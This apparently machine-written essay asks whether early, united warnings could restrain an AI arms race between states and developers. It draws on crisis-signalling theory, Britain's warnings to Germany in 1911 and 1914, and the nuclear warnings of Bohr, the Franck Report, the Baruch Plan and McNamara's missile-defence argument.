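# Coordinated warnings and crisis signalling in an AI arms race

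## What a warning is and how it could restrain a race

An AI arms race is a contest in which states or companies hurry to develop advanced AI because they expect their rivals to do the same. People inside such a race sometimes warn one another, or the world, that it is becoming dangerous. A warning is a message that a danger is near, or that an act will have a stated consequence, and it is meant to change what the receiver does. It is unsettled whether early, united warnings from a few leading states or developers could restrain an AI race. Much of the evidence comes from older rivalries over fleets, missiles and borders, and much of the theory comes from the study of crisis signalling, which is the words and acts rivals use to show each other their intentions and limits when conflict is close.

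In a hypothetical race, two countries each have two frontier developers, companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. All four chief executives think the next model may be hard to control and would like six more months to test it. None takes the six months, because each expects the other three to use the time to get ahead. The two governments could order pacing, a deliberate slowing of the most capable AI, short of stopping it. But advisers in both capitals say the winner may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so, so neither government will risk a delay that the other might not match.

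### Four kinds of message

In a deterrent threat, the sender says it will punish the receiver for taking a named step, for example by cutting off its supply of chips if it trains a particular model. Carrying out a threat usually hurts the sender too. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), a study of bargaining between adversaries, defines a threat as a commitment to do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the moment comes. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is only reporting what he would do anyway. If he says he will shoot, he has to convince the trespasser that he means it. Schelling kept the word "warning" for the first case, but ordinary usage covers both. He also observed that a threat of massive destruction deters only if it carries an implied promise to hold back when the receiver complies, so the receiver has to believe that promise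 as well.

In a shared-danger warning, the sender tells the receiver that a course of action endangers them both, for instance that neither country could contain a certain kind of model once it existed. The sender's resolve hardly matters, because the receiver has to accept a factual claim, either on the evidence or because the sender so clearly believes it.

Reassurance is a signal that the sender will not exploit the receiver's restraint or the sender's own lead. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. When the Soviet leader Khrushchev indicated that he would withdraw his missiles, he also stressed to President Kennedy that the Soviets knew they could not attack the United States successfully, so the Americans had no reason to strike first. To be reassured, the receiver must believe a claim about the sender's future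 conduct, but Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind even themselves to a policy, let alone their successors.

Incident notification tells another party that something has gone wrong and was not an attack. This can matter a great deal, for reasons Schelling set out in his analysis of false alarms. Radar operators may mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and on a fixed budget, guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely. A government that grows more afraid of attack will act on weaker evidence. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival reason to act on weaker evidence too. A prompt message explaining the incident can break this cycle if the rival believes it. But the rival has reason to doubt the message, because a government that had attacked would also call it an accident.

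### Cheap talk, costly signals and audience costs

A message that costs the sender nothing is cheap talk, so honest and dishonest senders can both send it. Any seller of a used car can say that it runs well. A seller who offers to pay for a year of repairs has sent a costly signal, because someone who knew the engine was failing would find the offer too expensive. *Robert Jervis*, Snyder's profile of the political scientist, recounts that Jervis drew a similar line in 1970 between what he called signals and indices. Indices are features of behaviour that an actor can't fake, because faking them would be too costly or because they are too much a part of what the actor is.

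Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways a leader can make a signal credible. Leaders can sink costs in advance, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that they will suffer for breaking. The penalty for breaking it, whether at home or abroad, is called an audience cost. In the model of Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, audience costs grow as a public confrontation goes on, which lets each leader learn whether the other would rather fight than settle. Schelling showed that the penalty must be large enough to change what the sender would do when the time came, because a smaller one harms the sender without persuading anyone.

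In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon tested whether real leaders read signals this way, using a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament. They found that tied hands and sunk costs both changed judgements of resolve, among leaders and the public alike. However, the experiment measured only survey answers. Clear cases of audience costs affecting actual crises since 1945 are hard to find, partly because leaders avoid threats they could not retract.

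Cheap talk can also convey information. A state that comes to see another as hostile may arm, seek new allies or strike first, so a hostile statement can harm the state that makes it. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, modelled crises in which states can respond in these ways. In his model, plain diplomatic statements can change what rivals believe about each other's intentions, and war can occur because a resolved state chooses to keep quiet when speaking would have avoided it.

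Most of this theory is about resolve, so applying it to warnings of shared danger takes some care. Mobilising troops shows that a state is ready to fight, but not whether engineers can control a new AI model. A developer that warns of a danger to everyone can make the warning more credible by holding back its own work. A company that delays a model loses customers and time, which it would be unlikely to accept if it did not believe in the danger. Even that signal is ambiguous, because a company whose model is late for other reasons can describe the delay as prudence. CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals about AI into four types. It cautions that companies may weigh the costs differently from governments, and that officials may misread signals when they lack the context to judge the technology.

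### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether a believed message changes anything depends on what the rivals want. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two partners in crime separately, and each gets a lighter sentence by accusing the other, whatever the other does. Both therefore accuse, and end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Even a prisoner who knows that the partner will stay silent gets a lighter sentence by accusing. An AI race has this form if each developer would most like to be the only one still racing. Such a developer has no reason to slow down even if it believes that its rivals are about to.

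The stag hunt, which Jervis takes from Rousseau, works differently. If all the hunters keep their posts, they trap a stag and eat well. A hunter who runs after a rabbit gets a smaller meal and leaves the others with nothing. Everyone's first choice is the stag, but each will stay only if he expects the rest to stay. Jervis lists ordinary reasons for doubt: another hunter may misunderstand the situation, be unable to resist a rabbit, or distrust a third hunter. Since each would stay if he were sure of the others, good information about their intentions can be enough to keep them all at their posts.

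Jervis adds that a prisoner's dilemma repeated indefinitely comes to resemble a stag hunt, since a player who cheats today can expect to lose cooperation tomorrow. Repetition helps little in a race that the rivals expect to have one decisive finish, but their beliefs about the prize can change. A company that expects the first builder of very powerful AI to win everything is in a prisoner's dilemma. If its executives become convinced that everyone, including the winner, would lose control of the system, racing alone is no longer their first choice. A shared-danger warning therefore has to persuade each rival both that the danger is real and that the others take it just as seriously.

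Planners can miss the cooperative outcome. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, whereas Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone built. If both built, the advantages might cancel out and the money would be gone. The memorandum concluded in favour of building, without mentioning that both sides might not build.

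Both games simplify heavily. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that they are usually inadequate models of the conflicts scholars use them to explain. Still, the games separate the question of whether a rival would stop if it trusted the others from the question of whether it does trust them. People who argue about AI races often conflate the two.

Trust in a stag hunt needs more than private knowledge. Suppose a researcher writes to each of the four chief executives separately to warn of a danger, and all four believe her. Each still doesn't know that the other three believe her, so all four keep racing. A single letter openly addressed to all four would work better, because each would see that the others had received it. A public statement signed by all four would work better still, because it would create common knowledge: everyone knows about the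 danger, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

Schelling's example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling found that moderate doubts need not spiral in this way if both men calculate calmly and each can see how likely the other is to shoot without good cause. In his worked example, peace holds when that chance is one in five on each side, and breaks down once it passes one in two on either. Peace therefore does not require complete trust, so long as the doubts are in the open. The spiral returns when people shoot from nervousness, or when fear leads them to act on weaker evidence.

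Talk can also make things worse. Jervis notes that a hunter who voices his suspicion of the others leads them to expect that he will run, which makes them more likely to run themselves. An announcement that "we would slow down, but our rivals never will" may have the same effect.

### What "early" and "united" mean

A warning is early if it arrives before the receiver has made commitments that are hard to reverse. A warning sent years before the dangerous model exists can still be late, because a government may already have promised its voters to win the race, or a company may already have borrowed heavily for data centres. Schelling's examples of commitment include a driver who is going too fast to stop, so that the other driver can only get out of the way. Audience costs also rise with each week of public confrontation, which makes it harder to back down. An early warning is therefore easier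 to heed than a late one, but it is also easier to dismiss because it usually rests on thinner evidence.

Senders are united if they say the same thing and would act alike. A jointly signed statement shows only that they say the same thing. Schelling imagined twenty men held up by one man with a gun and six bullets. They can overwhelm him if they are willing to lose six of their number and can decide which six. If nobody will go first, no threat they make is persuasive. The gunman can keep them from acting by threatening to shoot the first one who moves, or any two who talk together. Twenty AI companies that all want a slowdown may be in a similar position if the first to slow down loses its customers and they have not agreed how to share the loss. Companies and governments can also disagree. CSET observes that commitments are more credible when public and private leaders send compatible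 messages, and that a company's incentives may differ from those of the state where it is based.

### The case for such warnings, and the suspicion of a trick

Few organisations can build the most capable models, so a handful of senders could cover most of the race. If they warn early, the sacrifices needed to comply are still bearable. If they are rivals, their agreement is some evidence that the danger is real, because a company would not normally endorse a scare that helped its competitor. By signing a joint public statement, they also learn that the others share their fear. Players in a stag hunt lack this assurance, and each gains from cooperating only if the others do too.

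The main doubt is that, in a race, a warning can look like a trick to slow the rival. Jervis advises a state that wants cooperation to play down what it would gain by cheating and to stress or even exaggerate the costs of deadlock, but a state that plans to cheat would say the same. If the leader in a race calls for a pause, the others suspect that it wants to lock in its lead, and they suspect a laggard of wanting time to catch up. A joint warning from several leaders escapes some of this suspicion, but companies outside the group may see it as a cartel, and a rival government may see it as a bloc.

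A receiver that is sure of its own good intentions may go further and treat the complaint as a sign of guilt. Jervis cites a 1949 Senate hearing in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the Biblical line that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. But suspicion is sometimes justified. British leaders in the 1930s thought Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, and Jervis holds that their conciliatory policy helped destroy Europe.

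A warning can also backfire even if the receiver fully believes it. Once both sides regard an unrestrained race as the worst outcome, the game becomes what theorists call Chicken, in which each side tries to make the other give way. A sender that explains how much it fears disaster reveals that it may be the one to yield. Its rival can then demand concessions in return for cooperating, or keep racing.

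Jervis offers partial remedies in inspection and in splitting one large bargain into many small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word before it risks more. Both require work after the warning is out. A warning on its own seems most likely to succeed where the rivals already want to stop and lack only confidence in one another. How often real rivals have been in that position is a matter for history, and six questions make the cases comparable:

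1. Who warned whom? A threat from an enemy and a plea from a partner call for different beliefs.
2. How early did the warning come, measured against the receiver's commitments?
3. How united were the senders, in their words and in what they were prepared to do?
4. Through which channel did it travel: a private letter, an emergency line, a public statement?
5. What did it cost the senders themselves?
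6. What did the receiver then do, and would it have done the same without the warning?

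## Britain's warnings to Germany, 1911 to 1914

Twice in the three years before the First World War, a British minister tried to deter Germany during a crisis by warning that Britain might fight. The first warning was a public speech made three weeks into a colonial dispute, and the second was a private remark to an ambassador after fighting had begun. Britain had no formal alliance with France or Russia, only the looser understandings known as the Entente, so German leaders had to guess whether it would support the two countries in a war.

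### Agadir, 1911

On 1 July 1911 the German government told France that it had sent a gunboat, the *Panther*, to the port of Agadir in Morocco, which France was gradually taking over. On 21 July David Lloyd George, the British finance minister, told a bankers' banquet at the Mansion House in London that he would make great sacrifices for peace. But he said that peace would be an intolerable humiliation if Britain could keep it only by letting others treat the country "as if she were of no account in the Cabinet of nations" (Lloyd George, 1911, *Mansion House Speech July 1911*).

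A press cable in the Taranaki Daily News' *Germany and Britain* (1911) noted that Lloyd George had named no particular power in his Mansion House speech, and that newspapers expected the speech to moderate Germany. The threat was vague because he did not say what Germany must do or what Britain would do otherwise. It carried weight because he had used the word "humiliation" in front of the press and would incur an audience cost if he backed down.

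*Sir Edward Grey, Germany, and the Origins of the First World War* (Mombauer, 2016) reports that Germans widely condemned the speech and saw it as another "Olmütz", a reference to the 1850 agreement in which Prussia gave way to Austria. The talks went on until 4 November, when Germany accepted French control of Morocco and received part of the French Congo in return.

It is unclear whether the speech restrained Germany. The popular account in *This Day In History* says that it made clear France was not isolated, and that Kaiser Wilhelm II then told his foreign office to back down. But the same account describes him as reluctant from the beginning, so he may have needed little persuading, and his negotiators did gain something from the talks.

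The argument that the speech hardened Germany rests on later events. In February 1912 the German government announced a new naval bill, and the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, became convinced that the German navy might suddenly attack the British fleet. Mombauer lists the crisis and the speech among the things that had soured relations. Still, the speech can't explain the whole naval programme, because Wilhelm had been rejecting naval limits since at least 1906. The two readings cover different periods, so both may be right. A public threat can help settle the current dispute and also leave the other side determined to be stronger in the next one.

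### From the ultimatum to the war

On 28 June 1914 an assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and Austrian leaders blamed Serbia. On 5 and 6 July German leaders promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, a promise now known as the "blank cheque". On 9 July Grey told the German ambassador, Prince Lichnowsky, that Britain would never side with the aggressor in a continental war, which left open whether Britain would fight at all.

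Austria delivered its ultimatum to Serbia on 23 July. It had designed the terms so that Serbia would probably refuse, as the political scientist Jack Levy explains in his chapter of Goertz and Levy (2005), *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*. On 25 July Serbia accepted most of the demands and evaded the rest, while the tsar authorised military preparations short of mobilisation. On 26 July Grey invited France, Germany and Italy to send their ambassadors to a conference in London. Germany and Austria refused. The German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, said on 26 July that he was sure England would stay neutral.

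By 27 July Lichnowsky was reporting that Grey had turned against Germany. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was unmoved, but the Kaiser took the reports seriously. He also thought Serbia's conciliatory reply had removed every cause for war, and he proposed that Austria occupy the Serbian capital and stop there while the other powers mediated. Bethmann held back this "Halt in Belgrade" proposal for twelve hours on 28 July and deleted the Kaiser's remark that war was no longer necessary. Austria declared war on Serbia the same day.

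On 29 July Austrian guns bombarded Belgrade. The tsar ordered general mobilisation, cancelled it, and then ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria. The British cabinet met and, as one minister recorded, "decided not to decide". Grey proposed his own Halt in Belgrade plan. Then, without the cabinet's approval, he told Lichnowsky that Britain could not stand aside from a continental war that involved France. In *Prince Lichownowsky's Reply to Sir Edward Grey*, Lichnowsky says he answered that he had always reported this to Berlin.

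Within hours, at 2:55 and 3:00 a.m. on 30 July, Bethmann telegraphed Vienna, urging the Austrians to accept mediation and the Belgrade plan and warning that Germany would not let them drag it into a world war. Count Berchtold, the Austrian foreign minister, delayed his formal answer but told the German ambassador that it was too late to change course. Meanwhile the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, was urging his Austrian counterpart to press on with mobilisation. The Austrian general complained, "Who actually rules in Berlin, Bethmann or Moltke?" That evening, after fresh reports that Russia was about to mobilise, Bethmann suspended his appeal.

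News of Russia's general mobilisation reached Berlin at noon on 31 July. Bethmann then agreed to German mobilisation, and his government gave Russia twelve hours to stop its preparations. Grey made a last conditional offer, which the Lonsdale Battalion's *A Popular History of The Great War* reproduces. If Germany put forward a reasonable proposal and Russia and France rejected it, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences. Otherwise, if France became involved, "we should be drawn in".

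Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August. Its war plan, the Schlieffen Plan, sent the army into France through Belgium, whose neutrality Britain had guaranteed in 1839. German troops crossed the Belgian border on 4 August, and Britain declared war that day.

### Why Grey did not speak sooner

Grey lacked the authority to say more. According to Goertz and Levy, about three-quarters of the Liberal ministers opposed British involvement. On 27 July he asked the cabinet whether Britain would intervene if Germany attacked France, and five ministers warned they would resign if the cabinet decided to intervene. Winston Churchill, then in charge of the navy, later wrote that an ultimatum from Grey would have broken up the cabinet. Even on 1 August ministers refused to send an army to the continent. Grey wanted to prevent a war, but he also wanted the country united if war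 came, and an early threat might have divided it.

He also worried that a promise to fight beside France and Russia would not only frighten German leaders but also lead Russian ministers to believe they could take a harder line against Austria. Any threat made on an ally's behalf has this problem, because the protection that restrains the rival also makes the ally more willing to take risks.

Grey left both Germany and Russia unsure whether Britain would fight. He hoped that Germany would hold back for fear of facing Britain, and that Russia would hold back for fear of fighting without British help. Levy doubts that uncertainty makes people cautious, and cites psychological research in which people facing only bad outcomes tended to gamble. Bethmann guessed that Britain would stay out, and the tsar mobilised before the British cabinet had decided anything. Levy adds that Germany needed restraining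 more than Russia did, but that Grey could hardly have known this.

A private channel partly solved this problem, because Grey could say different things to different governments. On 29 July he told Lichnowsky not to count on British neutrality, while telling the French and the Russians that Britain had no obligation to intervene. He could not have done this in a speech like Lloyd George's, which allies and rivals both read in the newspapers. Mombauer finds that German leaders took the warning at face value and did not know how divided the cabinet was. Grey gave up little by sending the message, so it was close to cheap talk, yet Bethmann believed it, probably because it fitted Britain's clear interest in France's survival.

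A private warning can be weakened when another member of the same government tells the receiver something different. On 30 July the Kaiser complained that King George V had sent word through Prince Henry, the Kaiser's brother, that England meant to stay neutral. Grey was now saying the opposite, so the Kaiser considered the king a liar.

### Would an earlier warning have prevented the war?

Lloyd George later claimed that a timely warning from Grey would have changed the outcome. Levy makes the best-developed argument for this in *Preferences, Constraints, and Choices in July 1914* (1990) and in a later chapter, where he ranks four possible outcomes for each power: a negotiated peace; a local war between Austria and Serbia; a continental war that also involved Germany, Russia and France; and a world war in which Britain joined against Germany.

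On his reading, German leaders most wanted a local war, followed by a continental war, a negotiated peace and, last, a world war. They would risk a continental war to get a local one, but only while they believed that Britain would stay out of the early stages of a continental war. Austria-Hungary would not attack Serbia without German support. A warning that convinced German leaders otherwise about Britain before Austria-Hungary committed itself would therefore have removed a necessary condition for the war.

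The historian Luigi Albertini held that if Grey had given Germany the warning of 29 July by the afternoon of the 27th, Germany would very likely have restrained Austria. By the 29th, Austria had declared war, and its leaders would have lost credibility abroad and upset a fragile coalition at home if they had turned back.

Bethmann's telegrams are the main evidence. The historian Marc Trachtenberg objects that Bethmann was reacting to news of Russia's partial mobilisation rather than to Grey. Levy replies that the first telegram to mention that mobilisation described it as "far from meaning war". It was only after the news from London that Bethmann hinted at abandoning his ally and stopped worrying about how to put the blame on Russia. Something similar happened on 1 August, when a mistaken report from London suggested that Britain would stay neutral if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser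 announced that the whole army would march east, and Germany accepted the supposed offer before learning of the error.

Levy claims only that an earlier warning could have averted war "at least for a time". He also concludes that war was already probable by the time of the assassination, and that leaders had few options. German generals feared that Russia would be too strong for them by about 1917, and Levy expects that German leaders would have found another occasion to fight before then.

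Mombauer argues that Grey's attitude made no difference to Germany's resolve, because its leaders hoped for British neutrality without depending on it. They had heard earlier warnings. In March 1912 Grey had written that Britain might not be able to sit still if Germany tried to crush France, and Lichnowsky kept sending similar reports. Officials in Berlin distrusted Lichnowsky, and in February 1914 Jagow told him to be more optimistic about the English. The British army did not frighten them much either. In 1911 the Kaiser had asked his English hosts what use it would be to land 50,000 men on a continent where armies numbered in the millions. Herwig (2011), in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, likewise finds that decision makers in 1914 knew that what they were doing was dangerous.

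Much of the disagreement is about whom a warning had to convince. The telegrams of 30 July are hard to explain if Bethmann had already accepted war with Britain, although some historians dismiss them as a show to shift the blame. Their withdrawal that evening supports Mombauer's view of the government as a whole, since the generals had always been more willing to risk war with Britain. Mombauer also lists earlier warnings, but she writes that German leaders simply did not believe them. Her list therefore leaves open what they would have done had they believed one, as they believed the warning of 29 July.

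Grey could have warned Germany informally before 23 July, since he did so on 29 July without asking the cabinet. An earlier warning would probably have made Germany more likely to restrain Austria. But even a clear warning can fail, as China's did in 1950, and in 1914 the most likely benefit was a postponement of war.

### Timetables and thresholds

Historians can argue over whether 27 July was the last useful day for a warning because the armies of 1914 followed timetables. Austria could not invade Serbia before 12 August, and German troops had to enter Belgium on the third day of mobilisation. AI development has no such timetable. Developers cannot say in advance which model will be the first that nobody can control, so the sender of a warning can't tell whether it is early, and the receiver can always answer that there is still time.

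Many politicians in 1914 did not know their own armies' mobilisation timetables. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, learned only on 31 July how soon the army had to move into Belgium. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, thought he could use a partial mobilisation to put controlled pressure on Austria, and the army's new chief of staff failed to warn him that it would disrupt a general one. A head of government who gives or receives a warning in an AI race may similarly depend on engineers to know how far the work has gone.

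The risk of emboldening allies applies more directly to AI. If a government threatens to cut off a rival's chip supply, developers in its own country or an allied one may speed up because they trust the threat to hold the rival back. A warning about a shared danger carries less of this risk because it contains no promise to the ally, but in July 1914 it also had less effect. Grey repeatedly told Lichnowsky that a war would be the greatest catastrophe the world had ever seen, but Bethmann changed course only when he heard that Britain would fight.

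## Warnings against a nuclear arms race, 1944 to 1972

In 1944 and 1945, thirty years after Grey's warnings to Germany, some of the scientists working on the atomic bomb warned their own governments that it could start an arms race. Like the AI developers who now warn about their own products, they were helping to create the danger they described. Their warnings failed. In 1967 the American defence secretary warned the Soviet premier that missile defences would drive both countries to build more missiles. The premier rejected the argument, but within five years the two countries signed a treaty that followed the same reasoning.

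### Bohr's case for telling Stalin

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from German-occupied Denmark in 1943 and became an adviser to the Anglo-American bomb project. He expected the Soviet Union to build its own bomb and feared that the wartime allies would then race one another. He wanted the Americans and British to tell the Soviet government about the project before they had a bomb to use. In his later open letter to the United Nations, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, he recalled arguing that early consultations among the allies might create the confidence they needed to cooperate on everything else. The CERN Courier describes his proposal as a plan to share the technology openly with all nations, but the letter describes only discussions among the allies about how to make one another secure.

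The timing mattered because Stalin might be reassured if his allies told him about the bomb before it existed, but any offer to talk could sound like a threat if he first learned of the bomb after it had destroyed a city.

Bohr met Churchill on 16 May 1944, and the meeting went badly. Six days later he wrote to Churchill, praising the project's progress and warning that the weapon would change relations between countries (*Bohr Letter to Churchill*, 1944). Roosevelt was friendlier when he met Bohr on 26 August and, by Bohr's account, agreed that somebody should approach Stalin. But within a month Roosevelt and Churchill had settled on the opposite policy. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they rejected the suggestion of telling the world about the project and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Churchill also told his science adviser that Bohr ought to be locked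 up.

Bohr had reached Roosevelt through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who was not supposed to know about the bomb, so officials treated his warning as a possible leak. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, discussed the matter with General Leslie Groves, who was in charge of the bomb project. Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* records that both men saw little danger of Bohr revealing the project's more secret parts, so they were less worried about him than Churchill was. Bohr's warning came early, but he acted alone and held no office, and the warning never reached the government he most wanted to receive it.

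### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

By the summer of 1945 the bomb was nearly ready. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). A group at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, heard of this and wrote a reply within ten days.

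The Manhattan Project's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), usually called the Franck Report, predicted that the United States could keep the bomb to itself for no more than a few years, because scientists elsewhere knew the underlying physics. It said that without international control, a race was "certain to ensue" once the world learned of the weapon. Franck's group wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to foreign observers in an uninhabited place before using it on a city.

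The forecast was good. The Soviet Union needed four years to build a bomb, though Groves had thought it might need twenty. The four physicists who advised the Interim Committee replied on 16 June that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They had judged a demonstration as a way to defeat Japan, whereas Franck's group was mainly concerned with what would happen afterwards.

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then organised a petition to Truman. Seventy scientists in Chicago signed the version of 17 July, asking him not to use the bomb unless the United States had made its surrender terms public and Japan had refused them. They also warned that a country that set the precedent of using the bomb might open an era of destruction on an unimaginable scale. The petition went through official channels, where Groves delayed it, and Truman did not see it before the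 bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

After the war Szilard tried to address the Soviet leader directly in an article, "To Stalin". According to the editors' note, he would have preferred to send a private letter. He published the article because he could not get permission under the Logan Act of 1799, an American law against unauthorised dealings with foreign governments. Without that permission, scientists had no lawful way to warn the other side privately.

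### The Baruch Plan

The American government took up the idea of international control in 1946, when it already had the bomb and the Soviet Union was working on one. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) set out a plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, now known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They doubted that inspectors alone could stop a country from cheating, because the mines and plants that supply a power station can also supply a bomb. They therefore proposed that an international authority own the uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. A government that wanted a bomb would then have to seize a plant openly, and other governments would have perhaps a year to respond.

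Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the authority but added punishments. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different treaty.

| Issue | Baruch Plan | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The authority's inspectors could enter any country | At first, each government would police itself; in 1947, periodic international visits to plants |
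| Sanctions | Swift and certain punishment for violators | Each government would punish violators under its own laws |
| Veto | No great power could veto a punishment | The veto in the Security Council would remain |
| American bombs | The United States would give them up once the controls worked | All countries would destroy their bombs within three months of the ban taking effect |

The order of the steps was probably the hardest problem. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and stop its own research while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would give up its advantage by destroying its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. Each government could reasonably suspect the other of wanting to exploit the time between steps.

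The American plan included a clause removing the Security Council veto on punishments. Most members of the Council in 1946 were closer to Washington than to Moscow, so by accepting the clause the Soviet Union would have let its rivals decide when to punish it. Acheson thought the clause was a mistake because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were. When the UN's atomic commission voted at the end of December, ten members supported the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

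American conduct also weakened the offer. Two weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll, and in August Congress restricted sharing atomic information, even with Britain. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that AI researchers tend to treat the plan's failure as a warning about international control, although Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the Acheson–Lilienthal idea in 2024.

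### Would Stalin have built the bomb anyway?

Sceptics say that nothing Bohr proposed could have prevented the race, because Stalin wanted a bomb whatever his allies told him. The chronology supports this view. Soviet scientists began a small bomb project during the war, and spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, sent them detailed reports. When Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin on 24 July 1945, Stalin showed little interest because he already knew about it. Two weeks after Hiroshima he set up a crash programme, which continued throughout the UN talks. He was also unlikely to let foreign inspectors travel freely in a country that hid much of its industry and its prison camps.

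The same facts weaken the case for secrecy. Since Stalin knew about the bomb, Roosevelt and Churchill protected little by saying nothing, and he learned from their silence that they meant to keep the weapon from him. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports a related argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, who expects the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak even from a project as well guarded as Los Alamos. That would keep rivals close behind and leave a leading developer little time for safety work at the end.

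An early approach to the Soviet Union would probably not have stopped the Soviet bomb, and there is no record of Stalin offering to give up his bomb in return for candour. It might have reduced suspicion in the later negotiations, which was closer to what Bohr claimed.

### How a defence can feed a race

By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had long-range missiles and were developing anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) to intercept incoming warheads. ABMs are defensive, so it is not obvious why building them would make an arms race worse.

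Suppose two countries have 100 warheads each, and each believes it is safe only if 100 of its warheads could reach the other. One builds 80 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead. Only 20 of its rival's warheads would now get through, so the rival builds 80 more warheads, and 100 would get through again. Both countries have spent a great deal of money and neither is safer.

A missile defence can increase the number of warheads that arrive. The rival cannot test the interceptors, so it may assume that they never miss. Suppose it has 100 warheads and builds 80 more to overcome 80 interceptors. If half the interceptors miss, they stop 40 of the 180 warheads and 140 arrive, 40 more than if nobody had built a defence. Senator Edmund Muskie made this point in the Congressional Record in 1969. He worried that Soviet planners would respond to an American system as if it worked perfectly, whatever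 doubts the Americans had about it.

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, had added official estimates to the argument late in 1966. His *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* compared two versions of Nike-X, the proposed American missile-defence system. The table gives his estimates of American deaths, in millions, if the Soviet Union struck first in 1976.

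| American defence | No Soviet reaction | Soviet Union adds missiles |
|---|---|---|
| No Nike-X | 100 | No reaction needed |
| Light: extra protection for 25 cities, $9.9 billion | 15 | 90, after adding 200 missiles |
| Heavy: extra protection for 50 cities, $19.4 billion | 10 | 75, after adding 650 missiles |

The lower projected death tolls also depended on better air defences and more fallout shelters. McNamara called the middle column "most unrealistic" because he was almost certain that the Soviet Union would react. He also expected the final costs to be 50 to 100 per cent above the estimates.

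His case was weaker on cost, because whether attack was cheaper than defence depended on how much destruction a government thought it needed to threaten. If Soviet leaders thought that being able to kill 22 million Americans was enough to deter an attack, they could offset four dollars of American defence with one dollar of new missiles. If they thought they needed to be able to kill 66 million, offsetting each dollar of American defence would cost them about $1.67.

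The United States' own weapons programmes were the best evidence for the argument. The Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, which McNamara expected to have 96 launchers by 1970 or 1971. The Pentagon was developing a new submarine missile and a version of its Minuteman missile that carried three separately aimed warheads, partly as insurance against a much larger Soviet system. McNamara later wrote in *Long Road to Reykjavik* that it was reasonable but "perhaps incorrect" to assume a nationwide Soviet defence.

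### Glassboro, June 1967

McNamara wanted to negotiate limits before either country built a large system. The warning carried some political risk for the Americans. Congress had already voted about $168 million to prepare for production, and McNamara told President Johnson that it might "crucify" him for opposing a full system, according to a State Department history. Johnson held off authorising full deployment so that talks could begin.

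The Soviet response was mixed at first. At a press conference in London in February 1967, the premier, Alexei Kosygin, said that defensive systems help prevent people's annihilation and do not cause arms races. Six days later, the party newspaper *Pravda* described him as ready to discuss both offensive and defensive weapons, according to *Russians Agree to Missile Talks* (Anderson, 1967). In March Johnson announced that Kosygin had agreed to talks, but the Soviet government set no date.

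On 23 June Johnson and Kosygin met in Glassboro, New Jersey, and at lunch Johnson asked McNamara to explain his case. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* summarises the exchange. McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin answered as if the proposal covered only defences, and asked what mankind could gain from banning them while offensive arsenals kept growing. McNamara had said in an earlier speech that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. This had shocked Kosygin, who accused the Americans of taking a commercial approach to the subject. He also said that the war in Vietnam and the conflict in the Middle East had to come first.

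Some of this was misunderstanding. Johnson told Kosygin twice that he meant both offensive and defensive weapons, yet two days later Kosygin repeated his objection. Evan Luard, a British member of parliament, had already suggested in April that Moscow would be unlikely to give up its defences without some assurance about offensive missiles (Hansard, 1967).

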